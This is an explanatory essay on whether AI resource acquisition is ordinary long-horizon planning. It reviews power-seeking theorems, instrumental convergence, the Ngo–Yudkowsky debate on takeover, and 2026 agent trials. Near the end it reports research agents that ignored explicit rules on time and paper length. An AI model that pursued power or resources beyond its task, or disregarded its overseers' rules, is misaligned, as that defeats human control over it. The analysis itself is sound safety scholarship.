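# Is acquiring resources just competent long-horizon planning applied to the real world?

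## What does it mean to call resource acquisition "just planning"?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, resource acquisition means that an AI system gains control of money, computing power, allies or system access that it did not have when its task began. Some researchers consider this ordinary long-horizon planning, the ability needed to finish any hard project, applied to markets and institutions instead of equations or code. Others think it depends on separate knowledge, habits and opportunities, which a system could lack even if it were superb at technical work.

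Two trials from late 2026 illustrate the disagreement. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, describes how OpenAI's Astra, working alone, wrote the first machine-checked proof of an algebra theorem that Agata Smoktunowicz published in 2006. Her proof relied on three results missing from the model's library, so Astra found a different argument. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) also presents original work by its models, with solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. In the second trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models devise their own online businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Five businesses run by an OpenAI model, which Faisal (2026) identifies as Astra in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, sold nothing and lost between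 $18 and $254 each.

Anyone who wants an AI that is a powerful researcher but a poor operator outside the laboratory would like this gap to last. Whether it can last depends on its cause. The gap may close after some reading if the AI lacks knowledge, or with a different instruction if the AI is being cautious.

### The terms

A resource is anything that expands what an agent can do later, such as a household's savings or a neighbour with a spare key. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith suggests thinking of power in nearly the same way, as the number of options an agent has, and says "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking" does. Resource acquisition excludes whatever the agent starts with. The $1,000 that each business in the Andon Labs trial began with does not count as acquired, but a single payment from a stranger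 would have.

A planner is the part of a system that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A traveller who has to be at the airport by nine uses one when she works backwards from that time to decide when to set her alarm. The world model is the system's information, accurate or not, about which actions are available and what they lead to. The traveller's world model includes the timetable and a guess about the traffic. If her timetable is a year out of date, she can miss the plane even though her planning was faultless.

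Carlsmith defines "agentic planning" as using a model of how actions lead to outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by the system's own criteria. The examples are traveling from New York to San Francisco, safely felling a tree, and designing a component for a particle collider. These tasks require different skills, but the definition describes them all as one activity, and much of the appeal of "just planning" comes from describing things this generally. The definition excludes a system that writes an excellent business plan but doesn't use it to choose what to do, so testing whether a system can write a plan for a shop is different from testing whether it can run the shop.

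A planner needs a world model, and some problems supply one ready-made. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave Astra open problems from a class that includes scheduling and packing, and found that a single agent beat all human-designed software, usually in about half an hour. Each problem arrived as a file that stated the objective and the constraints. A shopkeeper has no such file and has to know already or find out which customers exist, what they would pay, and how an advertising platform treats a new account. Rybin's result is therefore strong evidence about Astra's planning ability but gives little evidence about its knowledge of trade. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a more extreme case. Carlsmith counts it as a planner, but its world model covers only the board, so it can't represent the question of what it could do with more computing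 power.

"Horizon" can mean how long a task runs or how far ahead a planner weighs consequences. A gardener who spends an afternoon planting an asparagus bed is planning for a crop three years away. A night watchman may work for eight hours and think no further than the next round. An AI system could spend a week on a proof and give no weight to anything that happens afterward.

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, as when a baker buys flour to make bread. Acquiring resources is usually an instrumental subgoal, though Carlsmith allows that a system might come to value power for its own sake. A disposition is what a system tends to do when it could do several things. For example, most locksmiths have the ability to open their neighbours' front doors but no disposition to do it.

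A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In the shop trial, the harness gave Astra a bank account, a browser and email. Without these, Astra could not have sold anything, however well it planned. Confinement means limiting a planner's goals, horizon, actions or knowledge to one field of work.

### Three claims under one phrase

People who say that acquiring resources is just planning may mean one of three things. The identity claim is that a system uses the same mental machinery to acquire resources as it uses for other hard projects. The correlation claim is only that systems which improve at other hard work also improve at acquiring resources. The inseparability claim is that no system can be strong at research and engineering yet weak at acquiring resources. If true, the inseparability claim would make the plan for a powerful but limited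 AI researcher unworkable. The plan could still work if the other two claims were true.

Even if planning and acquiring resources use the same machinery, a system could plan well and never learn to acquire resources. A chess master who has never heard of bridge could use much of the same search through moves and replies in both games, but will lose at bridge until somebody explains the bidding. How reassuring this is depends on how fast a good planner learns the missing skill once it has the chance, and good planners may well learn fast.

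Correlation is even weaker evidence about mechanism. A child's height and vocabulary rise together for years, though they depend on different mechanisms. Something similar could easily happen with AI, because developers improve many things in one release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the predecessor to GPT-6.2 Astra, presents the model as the best available at software engineering, science, browsing and professional work. Scores for proofs and commerce could rise together through a series of such releases only because developers were training for both. In that case, the scores would stop rising together as soon as developers stopped training for one of them.

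Inseparability could be true even if identity were false. Suppose that scientific and commercial skill sit in separate parts of a model, but the only affordable way to give a model scientific skill is to train it on a vast body of internet text, which also teaches how banks, companies and persuasion work. The two skills would then always appear together because of the training data. Carlsmith similarly observes that training on large collections of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. Better data might remove this kind of obstacle, so it matters whether "no system can" means never or only not with current methods.

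### Reason, ability and disposition

An agent has a reason to acquire a resource when the resource would help with its goal. It is able to acquire the resource if trying would succeed, and it is disposed to acquire it if it tends to try. People arguing about AI often conflate these, usually by assuming that an agent with a reason to acquire resources is disposed to do so.

Planning skill alone does not predict power-seeking, as Carlsmith's example of a billion dollars illustrates. Most people could find a use for the money, but for most of them it makes little sense to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low. Yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The people and their wants are the same in both cases, and only the difficulty of getting the money differs. Carlsmith concludes that power-seeking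 depends on the combination of capabilities, objectives and circumstances.

A system can also have the reason and the ability to acquire resources but lack the disposition. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, through a fault in its objectives, plans to send electricity only to town A. It knows enough about the world to see that breaking into other computers might help it work out how, but its planning never considers such options. Training might produce systems like that, since developers will presumably penalise any grab for power that they observe. Carlsmith welcomes the possibility but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system has to plan with a broad and accurate picture of the world while consistently ignoring the places where power would help. By contrast, an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and loses it by misjudging a share price fails through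 lack of skill rather than a fault in its objectives.

Astra's lack of sales fits more than one of these descriptions. In Faisal's account of the shop trial, the model would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it read a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, which looks like disposition. But Andon Labs said that Astra had come out ahead of its rivals by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Over 77 hours that calculation may have been correct, in which case there was little reason to try harder. Inability is also possible, and five results of zero are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

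The theorem trial had the same ambiguity, which the test's rules happened to resolve. According to Faisal, Astra submitted a partial proof after about 47 minutes and reported the task unsolved, having spent roughly $8. The benchmark does not let a model give up before it has spent $20, so Astra had to continue, and it finished the proof within the hour. Under a more lenient rule, Astra would have been recorded as unable to prove the theorem.

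A fair test of ability therefore has to instruct the model to get the resource, give it the tools and permission to do so, and keep it working when it would otherwise stop. Tests of disposition leave the choice to the model. In one that OpenAI describes, a model faces a difficult or impossible task, and the evaluators check whether it goes beyond the scope they authorised. A model that never does so in such a test may still be able to.

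### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that acquiring resources and planning are the same ability would be transfer between them. Suppose developers train a model further on engineering alone, with no commerce in the data, and test its trading before and after, giving it the same market briefing both times. If it trades much better after the training, the natural explanation is that engineering and trading use shared machinery. Researchers could also disable the parts of the model that are active during long technical projects and check whether its trading suffers as well. It would count against the claim if a model planned engineering work well but traded badly despite having the facts, the tools and the willingness to trade. It would also count against the claim if one intervention damaged technical planning but spared commerce, and another did the reverse.

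How alike the two activities seem to people should carry little weight. Carlsmith thinks arguments of the form "humans do this task using that capability, so AI will need it too" have a poor track record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little big-picture understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected automated driving to require a good deal of it.

The correlation claim is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare scores across many models. The claim gains support if the scores rise together, and loses support if a series of models improves greatly at research without improving at getting resources. Models not trained on business tasks are more useful here than others, because a rise in their business scores would also bear on the identity claim. The comparison is misleading if cautious models score zero for declining to trade, since their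 scores look the same as those of models that tried and failed.

A single system could refute the claim that research ability and the ability to acquire resources are inseparable. It would have to do research and engineering at a high level, fail to acquire resources under a fair test of ability, and keep failing after a modest amount of reading and practice, because a weakness that is so easily fixed offers no protection. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it does no research, and a model that refuses to acquire resources doesn't qualify because it may still be able to. Support for the claim could only build up gradually, as developers try to withhold or remove the skill and repeatedly find that research ability is lost too or that the skill comes back. Even many such failures would not prove the claim, because it also covers systems that nobody has tried to build.

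The answer may also differ from one resource to another. Finding a flaw in a computer system is both engineering and a way of gaining access, so it is hard to describe a first-rate security engineer who is weak at gaining access. Winning allies overlaps less obviously with engineering. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability lists research, engineering, business strategy, hacking and persuasion, but a system qualifies by outperforming the best humans on some set of such tasks. The definition leaves open whether a system that excels at some of these tasks would also excel at the others.

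## How does getting resources arise from ordinary planning?

Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have written programs that can plan in any field, given a description of it. This is called domain-independent planning, and the program works from two files. One lists the available actions, what must be true before each action, and what changes after it. The other lists the objects involved, the starting situation, and the goal. Many of these programs read a common format, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so the same program can plan deliveries or a factory schedule without changes to its code.

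In a delivery problem, driving from Leeds to York might require the truck to be in Leeds with at least ten litres of fuel, and leave it in York with ten litres less. In a factory problem, pressing a door panel might use one sheet of steel and add one panel. The planner starts from the opening situation, finds the possible actions, computes the situation each would produce, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. There are too many sequences to try them all, so planners look at promising situations first. They often judge how promising a situation is by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never undo or use up anything. The planner derives this version from the files that describe the original problem, so nobody has to write separate guidance for each kind of problem.

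This kind of planning represents resources such as fuel and steel as quantities that actions use up or add to. If the tank holds too little fuel to reach York, the planner adds a stop at a filling station because no sequence of actions reaches the goal without one. It can add this stop without having a separate goal of acquiring fuel.

### A 30-day job

Suppose an agent has 30 days to complete a job of 1,200 units of computation, and its one machine does 20 units a day. Its planning program searches over two actions. "Work" takes a day and adds 20 units for every machine the agent has. "Obtain machines" takes six days, during which the agent's own machine is idle, and adds two machines. Working for all 30 days yields 600 units, half of what the job needs. Obtaining the machines first leaves 24 days at 60 units a day, or 1,440 units. Only the second plan completes the job, so the search returns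 it. The program has no built-in preference for machines. If the agent had started with three of them, the same search would have returned a plan consisting only of work.

Acquiring more machines can also help when the planner could meet the deadline without them. One machine finishes a 500-unit job in 25 days, which is within the deadline. Three machines finish it in 8.3 days, or about 14.3 days including the six spent acquiring the extra machines. A planner told only to meet the deadline could return either plan, but one told to finish as early as possible acquires the machines. At 180 units both plans take nine days, and for smaller jobs acquiring the machines takes more time than it saves.

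The example so far assumes that the attempt to get machines always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds 30% of the time and the job is 600 units. If the planner works alone, it is certain to finish on the last day. If it tries to get machines and fails, it has 24 days left at 20 units a day, enough for only 480 units. A planner that maximises its chance of finishing therefore works alone, because that gives it a 100% chance instead of 30%. If the job goes back up to 1,200 units and the odds stay at 30%, the planner goes back to trying to get machines, because it can't finish alone.

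Every version uses the same search, but the goal and the file's information about acquiring machines differ, and that information can be wrong. If the file wrongly lists attempts to acquire machines as always succeeding, an agent in a hurry will gamble on a 600-unit job that it could have finished safely. If the file has no entry for acquiring machines, the planner will report that the 1,200-unit job is impossible, however good its search.

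Programs like these use the same search to schedule a factory and to get machines, so as far as the search is concerned, acquiring resources is just planning. But each task needs its own knowledge. A program could schedule a factory superbly and still be useless at getting machines because nobody had described how to get them. "Obtain machines" is a single line here, but in practice it means finding out who controls the spare machines, persuading or paying them, and setting the machines up. Each step would need its own entry with its own costs and odds. A trained AI model doesn't keep its knowledge in a separate file, so we need experiments to find out how cleanly its planning and knowledge can be separated.

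### From one job to most goals

Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that what happens in this example happens with nearly any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental subgoals. He lists five: surviving, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* recounts Bostrom's view that even an agent that wants only to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. Bostrom combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. If both are right, we could predict some of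 what a very capable agent will do without knowing what it wants.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, applies the argument to plans instead of agents. Wentworth claims that if all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of the workable ones would involve acquiring resources, even if the AI only wrote plans down and never acted on them. One commenter objected that the same argument could be made about winning a chess game against a grandmaster, where the commenter said it clearly fails. The commenter guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unproved. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had used the same problem to make the opposite point, imagining an agent that turns the whole planet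 into computing hardware to find a proof.

The 30-day example suggests that an agent will plan to acquire resources if it can get more and either needs them to reach its goal or would save time by having them. A chess program has no way to get more, whereas Minsky's agent can take the planet's resources and believes that the proof requires them.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the informal argument. It places an agent in a Markov decision process, a simple model of the world with a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ near 1 is very patient.

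They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward for each state, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect for that goal starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for starting in s. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

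Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With ten states its POWER is 10/11, and with a hundred it is 100/101. More options always help, but on these assumptions most of the benefit comes from the first few.

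The theorem about keeping options open applies to an agent that can go left or right at a fork. Going right is optimal for at least as many goals as going left if two conditions hold. First, everything the agent could do after going left must have a counterpart among the things it could do after going right, once we relabel the states. Second, the agent must be able to enter each region only by choosing it at the fork. If the right side also offers something extra worth having, going right can be optimal for more goals than going left.

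"Most goals" here refers to a count over every possible way of shuffling a given assignment of rewards among the states. For each version that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that makes right better, so left is never better in more versions than right is. Turner and colleagues also prove a related result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. These agents tend to end up where there are more final situations to choose from, so they tend to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though most of those assignments look nothing like the game's real scoring.

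"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also gives an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. The 30-day job shows one reason why it is difficult to extend the proofs to resources. Free resources only add options. An agent with three machines can do anything an agent with one can do, since it can leave two switched off. But if acquiring resources uses up time or anything else the agent has, it also removes some options. An agent that has spent six days getting the extra machines can no longer have 100 units finished by day five.

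In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents an agent's position as the set of gambles over final outcomes that it could bring about. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus others that improve the agent's odds whatever it wants, then practically every agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) will choose the larger position. Gaining money, energy or computing power roughly fits this description, though Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization" and that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

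Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants to achieve one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal, and less about agents in a world of many competing powers.

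### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Gallow mainly objects that something can be valuable to have but not worth pursuing, like the billion dollars in Carlsmith's example. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, a job of under 180 units, would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way.

One reply is that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the drawbacks are small without knowing what the agent wants. That seems too strong for jobs the agent wants to finish early. If our agent could obtain its two machines in one day instead of six, acquiring them would save time on any job above 30 units. This follows from the arithmetic and the wish to finish early. Skill at acquiring resources can therefore create a reason to acquire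 them, which is a problem for treating reason and ability as independent.

Gallow also tests instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. In a one-off choice, such an agent is as likely to prefer any option as any other. Over a series of choices, it leans towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many situations, and towards choices that lead to more choices. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources. The tendency to favour further choices is also different from a tendency to favour survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will often play, because that branch contains more choices.

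Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what an agent can care about. Gallow lets the random desires cover the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions, so an agent might dislike taking time away from its digits of π. Tarsney's main results cover only desires about final outcomes. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so allowing for both need not remove the overall tendency to seek power.

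The 30-day example needs neither assumption, because the goal is known. Someone who gives an AI a large job and a short deadline can work out whether acquiring resources would help, without taking any view about random desires.

An agent may have a reason to acquire something and still not try to acquire it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most intelligent agents will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues' theorems do little to show how far an agent would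 go.

Thorstad also examines an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) that deals with resources directly. In this model, an agent can move resources between regions of the universe. It strips resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it gains by doing so, and from a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since people who don't care about coffee beans grind them up every morning. How the agent treats the region where humans live depends on how much weight that region has in its goals, and designers could make the weight large. The model supports the worry only if designers are likely to fail at this, which would need a separate argument.

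Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to the counting of goals, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Shuffling can tell us about a trained system only if training could easily have produced the shuffled values instead. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that language models already understand a good deal about human instructions. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and explained why. This is some evidence about what the model understands, but much weaker evidence about how it would act with tools in the middle of a task.

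Thorstad's Dreamland example shows the problem with counting states. It replaces the single state of being shut down with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The network contains more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If agents would behave this way, there is an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states doesn't reliably predict what it will do, and the argument about shutdown is much weaker. The objection doesn't apply to the 30-day calculation, which compares units of work and doesn't count states.

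Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, come closest to saying that seeking power is just planning. They imagine two people taking a bus to the airport, one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She is more powerful because her plan still works if something goes wrong. Levinstein and Rushing expect any capable agent with a distant goal to want plans like hers. This gives our agent another reason to acquire machines for the 600-unit job. Working alone, it finishes on day 30, and a single breakdown would make it miss the deadline. If it can count on getting the machines, it finishes on day 16, with two weeks to spare.

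Even so, Levinstein and Rushing doubt that wanting robust plans reliably leads to seizing resources that people need. What makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal, its abilities and what it starts with. A car helps a commuter only if she can drive. Someone who wants 100,000 Twitter followers could become famous, get rich and pay people to follow, write scathing posts, or take over the world and order everyone to follow, and which plan is best depends on the person. They put the chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%.

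### Choosing well and doing well

These arguments concern what an agent would have reason to choose. Turner and colleagues define their agent as optimal. Each action in its world has fixed effects, and its policy takes full account of them. The researchers acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expect their main conclusions to apply to such systems too.

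*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier results about optimal agents to many suboptimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A system that is bad at working out how to get resources, or at carrying out the steps, may not optimize that function.

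The theorems therefore give some support to the view that agents with many different goals have reason to keep their options open, and weaker support to the view that they have reason to acquire resources. They don't support the inseparability claim, because they assume the skill whose presence is in question. An optimal chess policy never loses from a drawn position, but we can't infer from this how well a beginner plays. Similarly, an AI can have an excellent reason to obtain two more machines without knowing whom to ask for them.

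## Do science and gaining power draw on the same skill?

In September 2021, two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued on Discord about whether an AI could be brilliant at science but bad at taking over the world. Taking over the world is an extreme form of resource acquisition, but much of what they said applies equally to renting two machines. Ngo hoped that AI systems would help work out how to keep AI under control before they became good enough at pursuing goals in the world to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thought the abilities were too closely related for anyone to count on that.

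Yudkowsky has asked readers not to summarise the exchange by naming a "main" argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular questions and would have given different answers to another person's questions.

### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo suggested that developers might build an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less of an agent. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Training on red cars would produce patterns very close to those needed for blue cars, he argued, so the system would be able to drive blue cars even if its developers didn't want it to. They might manage to make it refuse, but they couldn't prevent it from having the ability just by never training it on a blue car.

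Yudkowsky described the shared problem as a search for an input that some process will turn into a high-scoring result. In mathematics, the input might be a sequence of steps, scored by a proof checker. In business, it might be a series of decisions about what to stock, scored by profit. The planning programs that schedule factories and obtain machines fit this description exactly.

Yudkowsky also noted that people can design cars even though their brains have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". Another hint came from OpenAI's GPT-3, which handled a wide range of fields with one fairly simple design, whereas the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific fields. Ngo agreed that this counted against Hanson, but thought it also counted against Yudkowsky, since GPT-3 could reason a good deal while hardly pursuing goals at all. Yudkowsky replied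 that GPT-3 worked by combining huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, so it was a poor guide to systems that solve problems more deeply.

The car comparison is more persuasive than it should be because a car's colour has no effect on how it handles or where the roads go. A driver who switches from a red car to a blue one needs no new information, but a mathematician who goes into business needs a good deal of it, like a chess master who sits down to play bridge. Yudkowsky's wording is compatible with this difference, since it places the red-car system only "a few alterations" away from one that drives blue cars. Researchers would have to measure how many alterations separate a mathematician from a merchant.

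Yudkowsky thought Ngo's guess about how far apart the two skills are was predictably biased, because people who don't know what two abilities share will imagine them as more separate than they are. In his view, humans prove theorems by reusing ways of thinking that first helped them chip stone axes and deal with one another. Someone who understood how that worked would find it easier to believe that skill at proving theorems could extend to making axes and manipulating people.

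Ngo replied that ignorance also has the opposite effect. When we don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities, we tend to treat those abilities as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes, ears, or the parts of the brain that serve them. That person would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

We don't know how large either bias is, so together they leave the question about as open as before. The later exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky, in November 2021, quotes Ngo asking for either a full explanation of the shared structure or an impressive prediction made in advance, to distinguish a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong standard, since nobody asks calculus to discover a planet, and that the useful question is whether a particular thing in the world behaves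 as the mathematics describes. That is a fair standard for calculus, but the claim that training on science will also produce skill at gaining power is about what training does, and it could be false.

### What evolution selected for

Ngo observed that evolution hardly selected human brains for science. It selected them for surviving and getting on in a tribe, which is much closer to seeking power. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted this as literally true, but warned that people would still overestimate how far they could improve an AI's scientific ability before it also became capable of taking over.

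Ngo restated the idea as comparative advantage in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Someone watching evolution from the start might ask whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. They would not, because human intelligence is general but leans towards building civilisations. An AI might be just as general but lean towards science. Ngo accepted that the argument fails for a sufficiently capable system, which could gain power easily even if that were its weakest skill.

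A reply in the same thread pointed out that humans may have taken over the world before proving the Riemann hypothesis because few of them cared about it. To compare the two abilities fairly, we would have to imagine a history in which proving it was humanity's main goal.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection. He argued that a chess program considers only chess moves because its designers can specify everything it is allowed to consider. A person told to beat a grandmaster would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than learn chess, and for a harder task would acquire resources. Ngo agreed, but replied that this describes what a highly agentic system does with almost any task, and gives little evidence about how agentic the first AI able to do a particular task has to be.

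Yudkowsky used the same evolutionary history to argue for the opposite conclusion. Natural selection favored people who were good at making tools and outwitting others, and the brains it produced later built nuclear power stations, even though building them had never helped our ancestors have more children. By the same reasoning, practice at physics might produce the ability to scheme.

However, human history is evidence of transfer in only one direction. Humans had long practice with tools and rivals and were then able to do science too, but no species has practised only science and become good at intrigue as a result. Ngo also argued that human learning became so general because genes can't carry everything that parents know, so each child has to work out the world afresh. A neural network doesn't start again with each generation, and can instead store enormous numbers of specific patterns.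 Yudkowsky accepted this genetic limit as a valid reason why humans generalise so well.

Ngo's argument also has a weakness when applied to present systems, because it assumes an AI trained on science. Language models train on internet text, from which they also learn about business and persuasion.

### From proofs to experiments

Yudkowsky thought proving theorems was the kind of technical work least likely to bring other abilities with it. He could imagine a system that learned a vast number of shallow patterns by setting itself problems and solving them, with an outer program directing the search, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. It might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. It would still have goals of a kind, since mathematicians prove small theorems on the way to large ones, but those goals would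 all lie within mathematics. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, and said only that nothing in the theory ruled it out.

General-purpose models such as Astra produced the mathematical results of 2026, so their success doesn't show whether a narrow prover could have done the same.

The next case is analysing data that others have collected. The AI has to invent hypotheses about the real world, so it must model part of that world. People also have to understand and judge its answers, whereas a program can check a formal proof. Ngo stressed that modelling the world comes in degrees. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and data from a particle collider is very unlike what a person sees and hears while moving around. Yudkowsky granted that science on such data might be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

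Active science means designing experiments. The scientist needs a set-up whose result will differ depending on whether a hypothesis is true, so she has to predict what her own actions will cause. She also has to decide which information is worth gathering. A baker who charges £3 for a loaf one week and £3.50 the next, to see which brings in more, is solving the same kind of problem. An AI that can design good experiments therefore has a method for learning a trade it knows little about.

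Ngo thought that acting on the world also comes in degrees, and that good science needs far less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the capabilities a mind needs to do any of it. In the sixteenth century, making a single dose of an mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million.

The vaccine example works because the second dose repeats the first. Running a company involves more than repeating a price test, since it adds employees, creditors, and decisions whose results take years to appear. Ngo listed what a chief executive needs beyond pattern recognition, including long-term memory, motivation, and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The leader of a large laboratory needs some of these too, but a system could design single experiments well and still lack many of them. There is therefore a gap between active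 science and business, though it may be small.

Yudkowsky's conclusions were also less absolute than the car comparison suggests. When asked whether an AI could be good at designing molecular machines without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default". His claim was about what present training methods are likely to produce first, before somebody builds something dangerous, which is weaker than claiming that the two skills are inseparable.

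In the November exchange, Yudkowsky was much more dismissive of a safe AI that does better research on AI safety than people can, comparing it to "nonwet water", because he thought work powerful enough to save the world is dangerous however the system does it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, and thought precautions could keep a system safe up to a useful level of intelligence. Much of the disagreement depends on what the AI is for. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, while designing a better battery takes a much less powerful system.

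### Staying on course

A strong planner might still fail at business because it loses track of what it is doing. Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might be superb at finding patterns in the results but forget its purpose after a week or a month, because long-term memory is a particular skill that its training never rewarded. Yudkowsky thought limiting a system's attention span was a sensible precaution, though not enough to make it safe. Transformer-XL, a language model, worked on longer stretches of text than it had trained on, going from about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4,000. Ngo found this tenfold extension unsurprising, and Yudkowsky said a hundredfold one wouldn't be surprising either.

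If task length stretched in the same way, an agent trained on three-day tasks could work on month-long tasks after a tenfold increase and ten-month tasks, roughly, after a hundredfold increase. Running a long project differs too much from reading a long text for these figures to be reliable, but they show how quickly a limit on the length of training tasks could stop offering protection.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on long tasks more directly. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, a computer and full access to the web. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both,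 with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without help. But both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. Both finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use the rest. An agent that can't make good use of the money it has would gain little by getting more. The experiment covered only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and developers have since released stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with different surrounding software, showed nearly all the same failings when given one of the questions.

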